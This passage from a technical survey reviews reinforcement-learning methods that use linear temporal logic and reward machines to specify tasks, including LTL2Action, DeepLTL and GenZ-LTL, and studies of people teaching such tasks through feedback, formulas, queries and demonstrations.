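| Nearest fridge, then nearest table | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.59 |
| Table at (2, 1), then fridge at (2, 2) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.73 |

The best policy for F table starts by going left, and the best policy for F fridge starts by going down. The best route for satisfying both formulas goes to the top right corner, so the robot can't produce it by following one of these policies and then the other.

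All three routes satisfy the formula, so the robot here loses only time. In other cases, an agent can fail the task. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". A "myopic" agent, which treats "reach blue" as a separate task, had no reason to prefer either room and succeeded only half the time. An agent that took the whole formula into account always succeeded.

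### Learning a fixed list of tasks together

Formulas can still help an agent learn, because different tasks, once partly done, often have the same remainder. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) uses formula progression to find these overlaps. F(table ∧ F fridge) and F(chair ∧ F fridge) both become F fridge once the robot has made its first visit. The algorithm therefore learns three value functions, one for each original task and one for F fridge. It updates all three after every step, each as if its task were the current one, so a robot on its way to the table also learns about reaching the fridge.

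The method considers later steps when choosing how to complete the current one. When the robot arrives at a table, the algorithm uses the value function for F fridge to value the rest of the task, so a table near a fridge is worth more than one farther away. If the algorithm stores its values in a lookup table, it converges to an optimal policy for every task on the list.

The experiments used ten tasks, such as making a bed from wood and grass, on grid maps modelled on the game Minecraft. Five maps were random. Toro Icarte and colleagues chose another five out of 1,000 because joining the best policies for the parts of a task worked especially badly on them. They compared their algorithm with deep Q-learning on the separate tasks and with two hierarchical methods, which learn one skill per proposition and a controller that picks the next skill. On tasks with a fixed order, their algorithm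 reached the optimum, while the better hierarchical method settled on worse policies, most clearly on the five selected maps. Formulas that let the agent collect wood and grass in either order raised the best possible reward by 8%.

However, this agent can carry out only the tasks on its list and the parts of them that remain after it completes some steps. "Chair, then table, then fridge" needs a new value function, even if the agent already has one for "table, then fridge". In the worst case, the number of value functions grows exponentially with the length of the formulas.

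### Giving the remaining formula to the policy

LTL2Action replaces the separate value functions with one neural network, which receives the current state and the remaining formula. Part of the network processes the formula as a tree, with each operator connected to the parts it applies to. Every training episode starts with a new random formula. The agent receives a reward of 1 if progression turns the formula into "true" and −1 if it turns it into "false". Software generates both the tasks and the rewards, so nobody has to label examples.

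The main test environment, LetterWorld, is a 7 by 7 grid in which 12 letters appear twice each, in new positions every episode. The agent has 75 steps per episode. In one set of tasks, it must complete up to four sequences of up to five letters each, which it may interleave. This set contains more than 5 × 10³⁹ tasks, and training took 20 million steps, so the agent had seen fewer than one in 10³² of the tasks. In a second set, the agent must also avoid certain letters at each stage.

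Vaezipoor and colleagues also trained a version of the network on formulas first, in a world with a single state and one action per proposition, much like the button world with more buttons. The table shows this version's average total reward, counting a task that runs out of time as 0.

| Tasks | New tasks like those in training | Longer sequences | More sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 1.00 | 0.98 (15 letters instead of up to 5) | 0.99 (12 instead of up to 4) |
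| Letters in order, with others to avoid | 0.97 | 0.99 (6 instead of up to 3) | 0.64 (3 instead of up to 2) |

A network given the original formula without progression scored 0.32 on familiar kinds of avoidance tasks and about 0 on longer ones. A myopic agent scored 0.94 on the sequences of 15 letters, but with less than half the discounted return of LTL2Action. Being short-sighted mostly slowed it down, since LetterWorld has no doors that could lock and keep it from finishing a task.

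### Combining finished skills

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) trains an agent on single propositions and combines the results by arithmetic. This works because the agent learns a separate value for every goal it could reach. For example, the agent might have to pick up an object that is both blue and square, where a correct choice is worth 1, discounted by 0.9 per step.

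| | Blue square, 5 steps away | Blue circle, 2 steps away | Beige square, 2 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for "blue" | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Value for "square" | 0.59 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |

For "and", the agent takes the smaller value, which picks out the blue square. For "or", it takes the larger value. An ordinary value function records only the best available value, which is 0.81 for both "blue" and "square", so the agent could not use the smaller of those to decide where to go.

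This arithmetic handles conditions that must hold at one moment. For tasks that unfold over time, the method plans on the reward machine to choose the most valuable transition out of the current internal state. It then builds a skill that brings about that transition while avoiding the ones that lead to failure. The plan is myopic because it ignores distances in the environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that, in an environment without randomness, the agent will still complete the task if it can bring about every transition from every state.

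That condition rules out locked doors, and it can also fail in simpler environments. A reward machine for F table ∧ F fridge has a transition that requires the agent to be at a table and a fridge at once. The planner would choose this transition because it is the quickest way to finish, but the agent can't make it unless some square in the room holds both.

In an office grid, the agent practised 11 skills for 100,000 steps. It then carried out four tasks almost optimally without more training, while the other agents trained for 400,000 steps in each experiment. The hardest task was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol four rooms, all without breaking decorations. Of the comparison methods, only a hierarchical one learned this task. Starting from the combined skills and training further with Q-learning gave the best results overall.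 In a video game with image input, where the skills were imperfect, the agent was close to optimal on average, but small errors sometimes added up to failure on the harder tasks.

### Looking ahead along the automaton

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, plan with the automaton but let the policy see what comes next. The method works in four steps:

1. Software translates the new formula into a Büchi automaton, the kind that accepts a run if good events keep occurring forever.
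2. It lists the paths from the current internal state to a loop that satisfies the formula.
3. It turns each path into a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the charger while avoiding the table, then reach the fridge".
4. A learned value function estimates how well the agent would do on each sequence, and the agent follows the best one.

In the room with two tables, an agent whose policy receives the sequence "table, then fridge" can learn to walk past the nearest table to the one beside a fridge. For a patrol task, the sequence repeats the loop a fixed number of times. The agent trains on random sequences rather than formulas, and in LetterWorld the training sequences were at most three subgoals long.

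Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, which learns one skill per proposition and searches the automaton for a route. The table shows success rates on tasks much longer than the training sequences.

| LetterWorld task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 12 letters in order | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Reach 6 letters in order, avoiding another letter before each | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

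Another test used a simulated robot that drives between coloured zones. The robot could go to green or yellow but had to avoid blue, and the test was designed so that blue made green the dangerous choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, LTL2Action in 50.2% and GCRL-LTL in 9.2%. GCRL-LTL's rate was low because it chose its target without considering what it had to avoid.

LTL2Action gets no useful reward on endless tasks, since a formula like G F fridge never turns into "true" or "false", but DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL can attempt them. On a patrol between blue and green, DeepLTL completed an average of 4.2 rounds per episode and GCRL-LTL 3.1. DeepLTL can also use automata for tasks that LTL can't express, and it succeeded 96% of the time on one that required an even number of visits to certain zones.

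The length of a formula was a poor guide to its difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton had 656 states, but only 82% of the time on ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), which requires the agent to avoid five letters, covering up to ten squares of the grid, until it reaches f.

The 0.13 for LTL2Action is surprising, because Vaezipoor and colleagues reported an average reward of 0.98 or more on six-letter tasks of the same form. Jackermeier and Abate trained LTL2Action for 15 million steps on a mixture of tasks in which the avoidance sequences had two letters. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained it for 20 million steps on sequences of up to three letters, sometimes with two sequences at once. If this difference in training explains the gap, how well an agent handles new formulas depends heavily on which formulas it trained on.

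### Results from 2026

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, tests five methods on formulas like those in training and on longer, unfamiliar ones. Each method was trained for 15 million steps with a policy network of the same size. The five are the three methods above, RAD-embeddings (which gives the policy a learned summary of the whole automaton), and the team's own method, GenZ-LTL.

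The longer formulas have more places to go wrong, even for an agent that generalises perfectly. In LetterWorld the familiar formulas require 2.6 letters on average and the longer ones require five. If every letter carried the same independent risk of failure, an agent with success rate s on the familiar formulas would succeed on the longer ones at a rate of about

$$s^{5/2.6}$$

The last column of the table gives this estimate.

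| Method | Familiar formulas | Longer formulas | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar automata as well as longer sequences. By this rough estimate, length alone explains the drop for GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL, while GenZ-LTL and RAD-embeddings did slightly worse than length predicts. Only LTL2Action broke down because the combinations themselves were new. RAD-embeddings fell further below the estimate in the other environments, scoring 0.69 on coloured zones and 0.75 with a robot arm, where length alone would give 0.85 and 0.92. Each of these figures comes from only five formulas of each kind, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

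GenZ-LTL, from *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), did best although its policy is trained on one subgoal at a time and gets no information about later ones. Each subgoal has something to reach and a set of things to avoid. GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of a penalty that a reward elsewhere could outweigh. If the agent spends too long on a subgoal, it switches to another that would also make progress.

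The method also simplifies the agent's observations. The policy receives the distances to the zone it should reach and to the nearest zone it should avoid, instead of separate distances to green, blue, yellow and magenta zones. "Reach green, avoid blue" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" then become the same problem. This requires the sensors for different propositions to work alike.

Working on one subgoal at a time therefore did little harm here, even though the best policies for separate subgoals don't necessarily combine into the best policy for the whole formula. A policy that sees only one subgoal has far fewer situations to learn, which seems to help more in these environments than looking ahead. On the longer LetterWorld formulas, GenZ-LTL even needed slightly fewer steps per success than DeepLTL (13.1 compared with 14.3). But none of these environments has doors that lock, so a short-sighted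 choice rarely does lasting harm. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of working on one subgoal at a time, because GenZ-LTL handles avoidance and observations differently too.

The methods differed more on endless tasks. When the task was to visit five letters repeatedly while avoiding six others, GenZ-LTL visited a forbidden letter in 3% of test episodes, DeepLTL in 37% and GCRL-LTL in 56%.

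### New propositions

All these tests combine propositions from the agent's training. Vaezipoor and colleagues ran one small experiment with new ones. They represented each letter by three random numbers, the same in the formula as on the grid, trained an agent on 12 letters and tested it on 12 others. Its average return was 0.61, compared with −0.37 for random actions. The agent only had to find the square whose numbers matched those in the formula, so it didn't need prior training on the new letters. The word "fridge" doesn't match a camera image of a fridge in this way, and Guo and colleagues still list unseen propositions as an open problem.

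More propositions also make training less reliable. When Jackermeier and Abate raised the number of coloured regions from 8 to 20, success rates fell for both DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL. They suggest that in some training runs the agent never learns to reach a particular region, and so fails every task that includes it, however simple the formula.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) addresses how an agent learns what propositions mean. A person told to "get the dax, then throw away the blick" knows which step comes first but can't begin without knowing what a dax is. The agent starts with recorded trajectories labelled with the propositions that are true at each step, and trains a classifier to predict these labels. Given any reward machine over the same propositions, it uses the classifier to compute its own rewards and then learns the task by reinforcement learning.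 If rewards are rare, it also estimates its progress from a small set of value functions learned from the same recordings.

Li and colleagues tested this on a grid seen through images and on a simulated robot arm. The agent learned behaviours that never appeared in the recordings, while methods that learned to link whole task descriptions to behaviour failed with the same limited data. The agent composes only the test for success, so it still has to train a policy for each new task. Its reward also depends on the classifier, so it can learn to seek out states that the classifier mislabels.

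A designer can make retraining easier by adding useful intermediate stages to the formula. Suppose the charger is behind a door and the robot can't learn F charger because it almost never gets there by chance. The formula F(door ∧ F charger) is stricter, since every sequence that satisfies it also satisfies F charger, and its automaton can be used to give partial credit at the door. Software can search for such refinements and check that the new formula implies the old one. As with myopic skills, the risk is that the robot may have to take a longer route, because the refined formula forbids any shorter one that avoids the door.

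### What an unlimited language gives an agent

Temporal logic provides an unlimited supply of practice tasks, each with an automatic test of success. No fixed memory is enough for every formula, but the trained policy doesn't have to contain the memory, because software can build an automaton to serve as the memory for each new formula, as long as that automaton is small enough to build.

The policy's reliability is harder to extend to longer tasks. GenZ-LTL succeeded on 94% of the longer LetterWorld tasks, or about 98.8% per letter. If every further letter carried the same risk, its success rate would fall to 50% at 56 letters and 8% at 200. For endless tasks, a 3% chance of breaking a prohibition in each episode leaves a 5% chance of getting through 100 episode-length stretches without a violation. An agent with a fixed error rate per subgoal is therefore reliable only up to some task length,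 even though formulas can be arbitrarily long.

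## Can people teach agents temporal tasks?

In most of the work described so far, a designer who knew the notation gave agents their formula or reward function. The owner of a household robot probably doesn't know it, but can say "good" or "bad" as the robot moves, describe the task in words, or show the robot what to do.

### Rewarding a dog for every good step

Littman illustrates the difficulty with a virtual dog. People had to teach it to walk to a door without stepping on the flowers beside the path. Most people rewarded the dog for each step on the path, punished it for each step on the flowers and rewarded it for reaching the door. A dog that maximises these rewards may never reach the door, because it can collect more reward by pacing up and down the path forever.

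Suppose each step on the path gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the task ends at the door. On the last square before the door, the dog can take the reward for the door or pace on the path forever for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The reward for the door therefore has to exceed 10, or 1/(1 − γ) in general. With the discount factor of 0.99999 that Wang and colleagues used, it would have to exceed 100,000. A better scheme penalizes each step on the path slightly and stepping on the flowers heavily, but this means punishing the dog for walking where it should.

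The formula (¬flowers) U door needs no such numbers. A dog that paces forever violates it, because "until" requires the dog to reach the door eventually.

People training a virtual dog apparently don't expect it to add up its rewards. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) used a virtual animal-training task to test whether teachers expect a learner to try to collect as much reward as possible, or to take each reward or punishment as a comment on the action it has just taken. People's feedback fitted the second explanation better, both when they judged isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues drew the same conclusion in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

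The comments also depend on the learner's earlier behaviour. In an online study in Wang's thesis, people watched a dog over three episodes. They tended to praise the dog's first step in the last episode if the dog was improving, and to criticise that step otherwise. A fixed reward function can't represent feedback like this, because the same step in the same place can earn praise or criticism.

TAMER and COACH are two earlier methods for learning from human feedback. TAMER treats each feedback signal as a sample of a fixed reward function, while COACH treats it as a judgement of whether the action was better or worse than the agent's current behaviour.

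### Candidates, strikes and lessons

The method of Wang and colleagues also treats feedback as a comment on the last action, but the agent uses it to work out which formula the trainer has in mind. The trainer clicks "good" or "bad" after every move. The agent starts with a list of candidate formulas and already knows the environment, so it can calculate which actions are optimal for each candidate using the expiring operators of geometric LTL. A "good" contradicts every candidate for which the action wasn't optimal, and a "bad" contradicts the rest.

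When an answer contradicts a candidate formula, the formula gets a strike but stays on the list, so one wrong click can't eliminate the right one. The formulas with the fewest strikes are the current favourites. The agent chooses an action that is optimal for as close to half of these as possible, so that either answer counts against about half of them.

Suppose the 5 by 5 room has the table in the top left corner, the chair in the bottom left, the charger in the top right and the fridge in the bottom right. The robot starts in the centre, and the trainer wants it to eventually reach the fridge, written F fridge. The candidate formulas are F table, F chair, F charger and F fridge, and the trainer makes one mistake.

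| Move | Feedback | Strikes: table | Strikes: chair | Strikes: charger | Strikes: fridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | good | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| up | good (a mistake) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| up | bad | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| down | good | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The mistake briefly makes the charger the only favourite, but two more clicks put the fridge ahead.

This works for short lists. The patrol formula is one of about 3 million strings of six symbols, which would be too many candidates for one lesson. The trainer therefore breaks a mission into lessons, and the agent builds the candidates for each lesson from the formulas it has already learned. It does this with 17 templates. One turns F x and any formula Y into F(x ∧ Y), and another puts G in front of a formula. The most common sequence of lessons for the patrol was:

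1. F table
2. F fridge
3. F(table ∧ F fridge)
4. G F(table ∧ F fridge)

The sequence leaves out "table ∧ F fridge", which is part of the final formula. Without an F in front, "table" refers to the robot's starting square. A robot that starts elsewhere has failed before its first move, so the trainer has nothing to comment on. Wang and colleagues call a formula temporal if every proposition in it falls under at least one temporal operator, and they allow only temporal formulas as lessons.

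### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem concerns a single lesson. It assumes that a trajectory of L steps is enough to distinguish any candidate formula from the others, that the trainer makes at most e errors, and that the number of candidates is polynomial in the length of the formulas. The agent can then identify the right formula from a number of feedback signals that is polynomial in L, e and the length of the formulas.

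The proof uses a simpler algorithm that acts out each candidate 2e + 1 times. A wrong candidate leads to at least one bad action each time, and the trainer can mistakenly approve at most e of these, so the candidate gets at least e + 1 strikes. The right candidate gets at most e strikes, all of them the trainer's mistakes. With 20 candidates, L = 5 and e = 3, this takes up to 20 × 7 × 5 = 700 signals.

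A second result shows that the templates can build every temporal formula that uses Wang and colleagues' operators, with every intermediate formula also temporal. If part of a formula isn't temporal, the trainer first teaches a version with an extra F or G, which a later template removes. The final theorem combines the two results. Because the agent keeps at most two formulas from each lesson, the list of candidates grows slowly, so a trainer who chooses suitable lessons and rarely makes mistakes can teach any such formula with an amount of feedback polynomial in the formula's size.

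How rarely depends on L. The simple algorithm tolerates e errors in the (2e + 1)L signals for each candidate, so the error rate it can handle is

$$\frac{e}{(2e+1)L} < \frac{1}{2L}$$

This limit is 50% for L = 1, 25% for L = 2 and 10% for L = 5. In the user study, 4,739 of 14,505 signals (32.7%) were wrong, which exceeds the limit if L is 2 or more. Some lessons need a much larger L. To show that it is patrolling rather than making a single round, a robot has to finish a round first. If the table and the fridge are in opposite corners, this takes eight moves, and only the ninth can reveal the difference. L is then at least 9, so the proof holds only for error rates of less than 6%.

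The theorems therefore don't explain why the method worked with real trainers. They allow for the worst case, in which every mistake falls where it does the most damage. If mistakes were independent, strikes would work at any error rate below one half. With an error rate of 32.7%, a majority of 25 signals on which two candidates disagree would favour the correct one about 97% of the time.

But people's mistakes probably weren't independent. Wang and colleagues counted a click as wrong if it disagreed with their own LTL translation of the task. A trainer who praises any improvement, as people did with the dog, makes the same "mistake" repeatedly, so collecting more clicks doesn't correct it.

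### How well people taught

Wang and colleagues first compared their method with TAMER and COACH using simulated trainers. On four basic tasks, such as avoiding the chair, it needed far less feedback than either, and the gap widened when the simulated trainer had a 32.7% error rate. They then tried five complex missions, including the patrol and "reach the charger, then the chair, without touching the table on the way to the charger". TAMER and COACH learned none of them, even though Wang and colleagues had extended both methods' state to record the order in which the robot had visited the objects.

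The comparison gave the new method several advantages. The method started with templates suited to these missions, split the missions into lessons and had a model of the environment, so it could calculate an optimal policy for every candidate. The added memory was also poorly suited to the missions. If it records only first visits, four objects give 65 possible records, which turns the 25 squares into 1,625 states. Even then, no record shows which object a patrolling robot visited last. Recording every visit would show this, but the memory would grow without limit.

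COACH can learn some tasks in parts. Wang used it to teach a real robot, in less than two minutes, to move back and forth between a ball and a cylinder by training each half separately. The robot's camera showed which object was in front of it, so it probably didn't need to remember which one it had just visited.

Wang and colleagues then ran two studies, each with 20 people recruited through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, each person taught the four basic tasks. The researchers scored each lesson by similarity, the share of the robot's actions that a perfect trainer of the intended task would approve, averaged over 500 trajectories covering every starting square. Of the 80 lessons, 63 scored at least 0.9. The average similarity between two random formulas is 0.16.

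The exception was G fridge, "start at the fridge and stay there". When the robot started elsewhere, some people praised it for approaching the fridge, and the method failed. Their feedback fits F G fridge, "go to the fridge and stay there", which is what people would normally want from a robot that isn't there yet.

People who picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere more often were better teachers. Those who succeeded in at least three of their four lessons moved it 21 times on average, compared with nine for the others. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the program so that the robot moved itself to a new square if several candidates were left when the trainer tried to finish.

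In the second study, each person taught three of the five complex missions by breaking them into lessons. For every mission, more than 60% of participants reached a similarity of 0.9. There were only 59 attempts, about 12 per mission, so the true success rates are uncertain. Eight successes out of 12, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from 39% to 86%.

The threshold is also lenient for prohibitions. "Reach the charger, avoiding the table" has a similarity of 0.98 to "reach the charger", because the two call for nearly the same action everywhere. A robot that has learned nothing about the table can therefore count as a success. Suppose a run takes four steps on average and each collision with the table counts as one disapproved step. A robot that hits the table in 40% of its runs then has a similarity of 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9, but it satisfies the formula in only 60% of them. This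 affects the two missions with prohibitions most. Measuring satisfaction probability instead would have shown how often the robot did what the mission required.

A decomposition was sufficient if the templates could build the mission from its lessons. Of the participants' decompositions, 63.4% were sufficient, and 50.1% were also free of unnecessary lessons. Some missions succeeded even though a lesson had failed or was missing. In 25 of the 59 attempts, the final formula was closer to its target than at least one of the intermediate formulas. This may be a sign of robustness or a result of the lenient measure.

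Two earlier studies in Wang's thesis suggest that people can learn to break missions down. In the first, 20 people wrote their own lessons for missions in a home, without feedback. For a patrol between a door and a window, one person proposed going to the door, going to the window, and then alternating. Another proposed "learn the geography of the home", which the researchers couldn't translate into a formula. On average, 1.2 lessons per mission were uninterpretable. In the second study, another 20 people chose lessons from a list and got feedback after each choice on whether the earlier lessons were sufficient preparation for it. They needed 7.6 attempts per mission, compared with 21.3 for random choices. They also made 1.55 fewer unnecessary attempts on their fifth mission than on their first.

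These results concern only communication. The robot already knew the room and how its own actions worked, so the studies don't show that people could teach a robot that has to learn its environment at the same time.

### Could people write the formulas themselves?

Teaching a mission took nearly 250 clicks on average. Writing the formula would be much quicker if people could get it right. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students who had attended lectures on LTL and researchers who already knew it. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) extended the work to other groups and to LTLf, the version for finite sequences. The first three rows of the table come from the earlier study and the rest from the later one.

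| Group | Wrong descriptions of a formula | Wrong formulas for an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 57 US students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 US students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 22 UK students, LTLf | 16% | 21% |
| 18 UK students, LTLf | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly at a symposium on LTLf | 20% | 34% |
| 31 US novices, before any lecture | 48% | 66% |
| 24 US novices, after one lecture | 39% | 63% |

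Every group made more mistakes in writing than in reading. The groups answered different questions under different conditions, so small differences between rows mean little. The researchers at the symposium, for example, had 15 minutes and no introduction to the rules of LTLf, while the UK students answered theirs as homework after a lecture.

When people wrote formulas in the 2022 study, their most common mistake was leaving out "always". Without it, "if red is on, it goes off at the next step" applies only to the first step. Subramani and colleagues left out the same operator in their formula for the two levers. Others added an "always" they didn't need, as in (G red) U ¬red. Greenman and colleagues mistakenly call this formula unsatisfiable. It is true whenever red is off at the first step, because "until" then doesn't require G red to hold at any step.

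Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud forgot that x U y requires y to happen eventually. They took it to be true even if y never happens, as long as x holds forever. Someone who reads (¬flowers) U door this way would think it allows the dog to pace forever without reaching the door. The formula rules this out, but many people who have studied the notation wouldn't realise it.

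*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two readings of "x until y" that differ in whether x has to stop when y begins. In LTL it doesn't. One of the paper's examples is "no cookie until the homework is done". If x had to stop, the child would have to eat a cookie the moment the homework was finished. Similarly, a dog told not to step on flowers until it reached the door would have to step on some as it got there.

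### Translating from ordinary language

Software could translate a person's sentence into a formula, then turn the formula into a reward machine if the task has a definite end. Wang took this approach in the last part of the thesis, training a neural network to convert spontaneous English into geometric LTL. The agent could learn from spoken-style comments as well as from clicks. Wang tested the system with untrained users and a small robot in a room marked out as a 4-by-5 grid.

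Even a fluent translator has to ask which meaning is intended when a sentence is ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" may mean F blue, which is already true if the light is on now, or it may mean that the light is off now and comes on later, (¬blue) ∧ F blue. Greenman and colleagues meant the first, but some of their students wrote the second, which is also a reasonable reading.

Asking the person to check the formula is unlikely to help. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether specifications in signal temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average, no better than guessing. They also tended to approve specifications, so they did worse on the faulty ones, which a check is supposed to catch.

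### Asking about well-chosen examples

People may find behaviour easier to judge than formulas. Someone who can't read (¬flowers) U door can still watch the dog pace and say that it has failed. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) builds on this idea. Its program lists all LTLf formulas up to a certain size that fit the examples labelled so far. It then picks two and looks for a sequence of events that satisfies one and violates the other. If such a sequence exists, the program asks the teacher whether it is acceptable. If not, the two formulas mean the same and the program drops one without asking.

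In their main example, a robot has to deliver each object before picking up the next:

$$G\bigl(\text{pickup} \to X(\neg\text{pickup} \; U \; \text{deliver})\bigr)$$

At one stage, the program's best guess required only a delivery at some point after each pickup. It showed the teacher the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", which satisfies the guess but not the formula above. The teacher rejected the sequence, and the program switched to the right formula.

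The program can also ask in words whether something is missing. Here the answer was that a delivery should follow each pickup, which became the partial formula G(pickup → F deliver) and determined where the program searched first. With this hint, the program needed 16 labels instead of 20. If the program uses a hint only to rank candidates, even a wrong hint can't prevent it from finding the right formula.

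The program found all 36 target formulas, from up to 5.1 million candidates, when it compared all rival formulas. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when sequences were unrestricted and 2.5 when an environment limited what could happen. Those totals are far lower than the 250 clicks per mission in Wang and colleagues' study, but the program's teacher was a simulation that never gave a wrong label.

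Without that assumption the method is fragile, because it permanently discards a candidate formula after a single contradiction. If a person labels 16 examples and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of no mistakes is only 44%, and any mistake eliminates the right formula. A natural remedy would be to discard a candidate only after several contradictions, but this would require more questions.

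### Learning from demonstrations

A teacher can also show the robot what to do, but demonstrations leave open which of their features matter. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) gives the example of setting a table. One formula requires placing the bowl and never placing the fork. A stricter formula also requires placing the plate before the bowl. If the teacher happens to place the plate first, the demonstration satisfies both formulas.

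Their method assigns a probability to each formula and updates it after every demonstration. It favours strict formulas, because behaviour that satisfies many conditions would be a coincidence if they weren't required. Each extra condition doubles a formula's odds with every demonstration that meets it. If the stricter formula starts with a probability of 0.3, two demonstrations with the plate first raise it to 0.63, and five raise it to 0.93. So if the person places the plate first only out of habit, more demonstrations make the robot more confident that the order is required.

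Shah and colleagues' robot therefore performs the task in a way that it estimates has about an even chance of being acceptable, and asks the teacher whether it is. Here it would place the bowl without the plate. If the teacher accepts this, the stricter formula becomes very unlikely. In simulations, two demonstrations followed by such questions led to beliefs closer to the true formula than an equal total number of examples consisting only of demonstrations.

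In one study, 27 people each taught a real robot arm to set a table by giving two demonstrations and judging three attempts the robot chose. In its three final attempts, the robot set the table correctly for all 27. But its most probable formula was correct for only 14 of the 21 people who taught a fixed arrangement, and for two of the six who taught one with optional and forbidden objects. Three correct attempts in one setting therefore don't show that the robot has learned the right formula. If its formula wrongly requires the plate to come first, the robot will still set this table correctly, but it may not put out a bowl in a house without plates.

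The method considers only combinations of things to avoid, things to do and the order in which to do them, so it can't learn a patrol. Like Roy and Huang's method, it assumes that the teacher's verdicts are always right.

### Learning rewards from people's judgements

An agent can learn a reward function, rather than a formula, from people's judgements. A person rates whole sequences of behaviour or says which of two is better, and a program looks for rewards that fit the answers. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) points out that most such methods assume the person scores each step independently and adds up the scores. This amounts to assuming a Markov reward function.

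The assumption fails when the order of steps matters. In one of Early and colleagues' tasks, an agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only after collecting a key. Suppose two runs contain the same steps, but one goes to the key first and the other goes to the treasure first. A Markov model gives both runs the same total, whatever rewards it learns, while a person would rate the run that starts with the key higher.

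Their solution adds a hidden state to the model. The model updates this state at every step and uses it to calculate the reward, and it learns how to do both from the ratings. During training, the agent sees the hidden state alongside the environment's state, just as it would see an automaton's state in a product environment, but nobody has to write a formula or name the propositions.

Early and colleagues compared several such models with a Markov one on four navigation tasks. In the most complex, the value of the treasure depended on how long the agent had spent in a charging zone. The mean squared error of the predicted ratings was 7.78 for the Markov model and 0.125 for the best model with memory. Agents trained with that model came closest to the performance of agents that received the true rewards and hidden states, and outperformed them on one task. The memory was also partly readable,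 since in the key task it formed separate clusters for having and not having the key. The clusters were easier to see because the researchers had limited the memory to two numbers, which they knew would be enough.

A program generated all the ratings. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of them had to be swapped at random before the best model did as badly as the Markov model did with correct ratings. But people's errors often follow a pattern. Early and colleagues mention the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. A model with memory can learn this bias along with the task, and it may be impossible to tell from ratings alone whether a person wanted the fridge visited last or just remembered the ending best.
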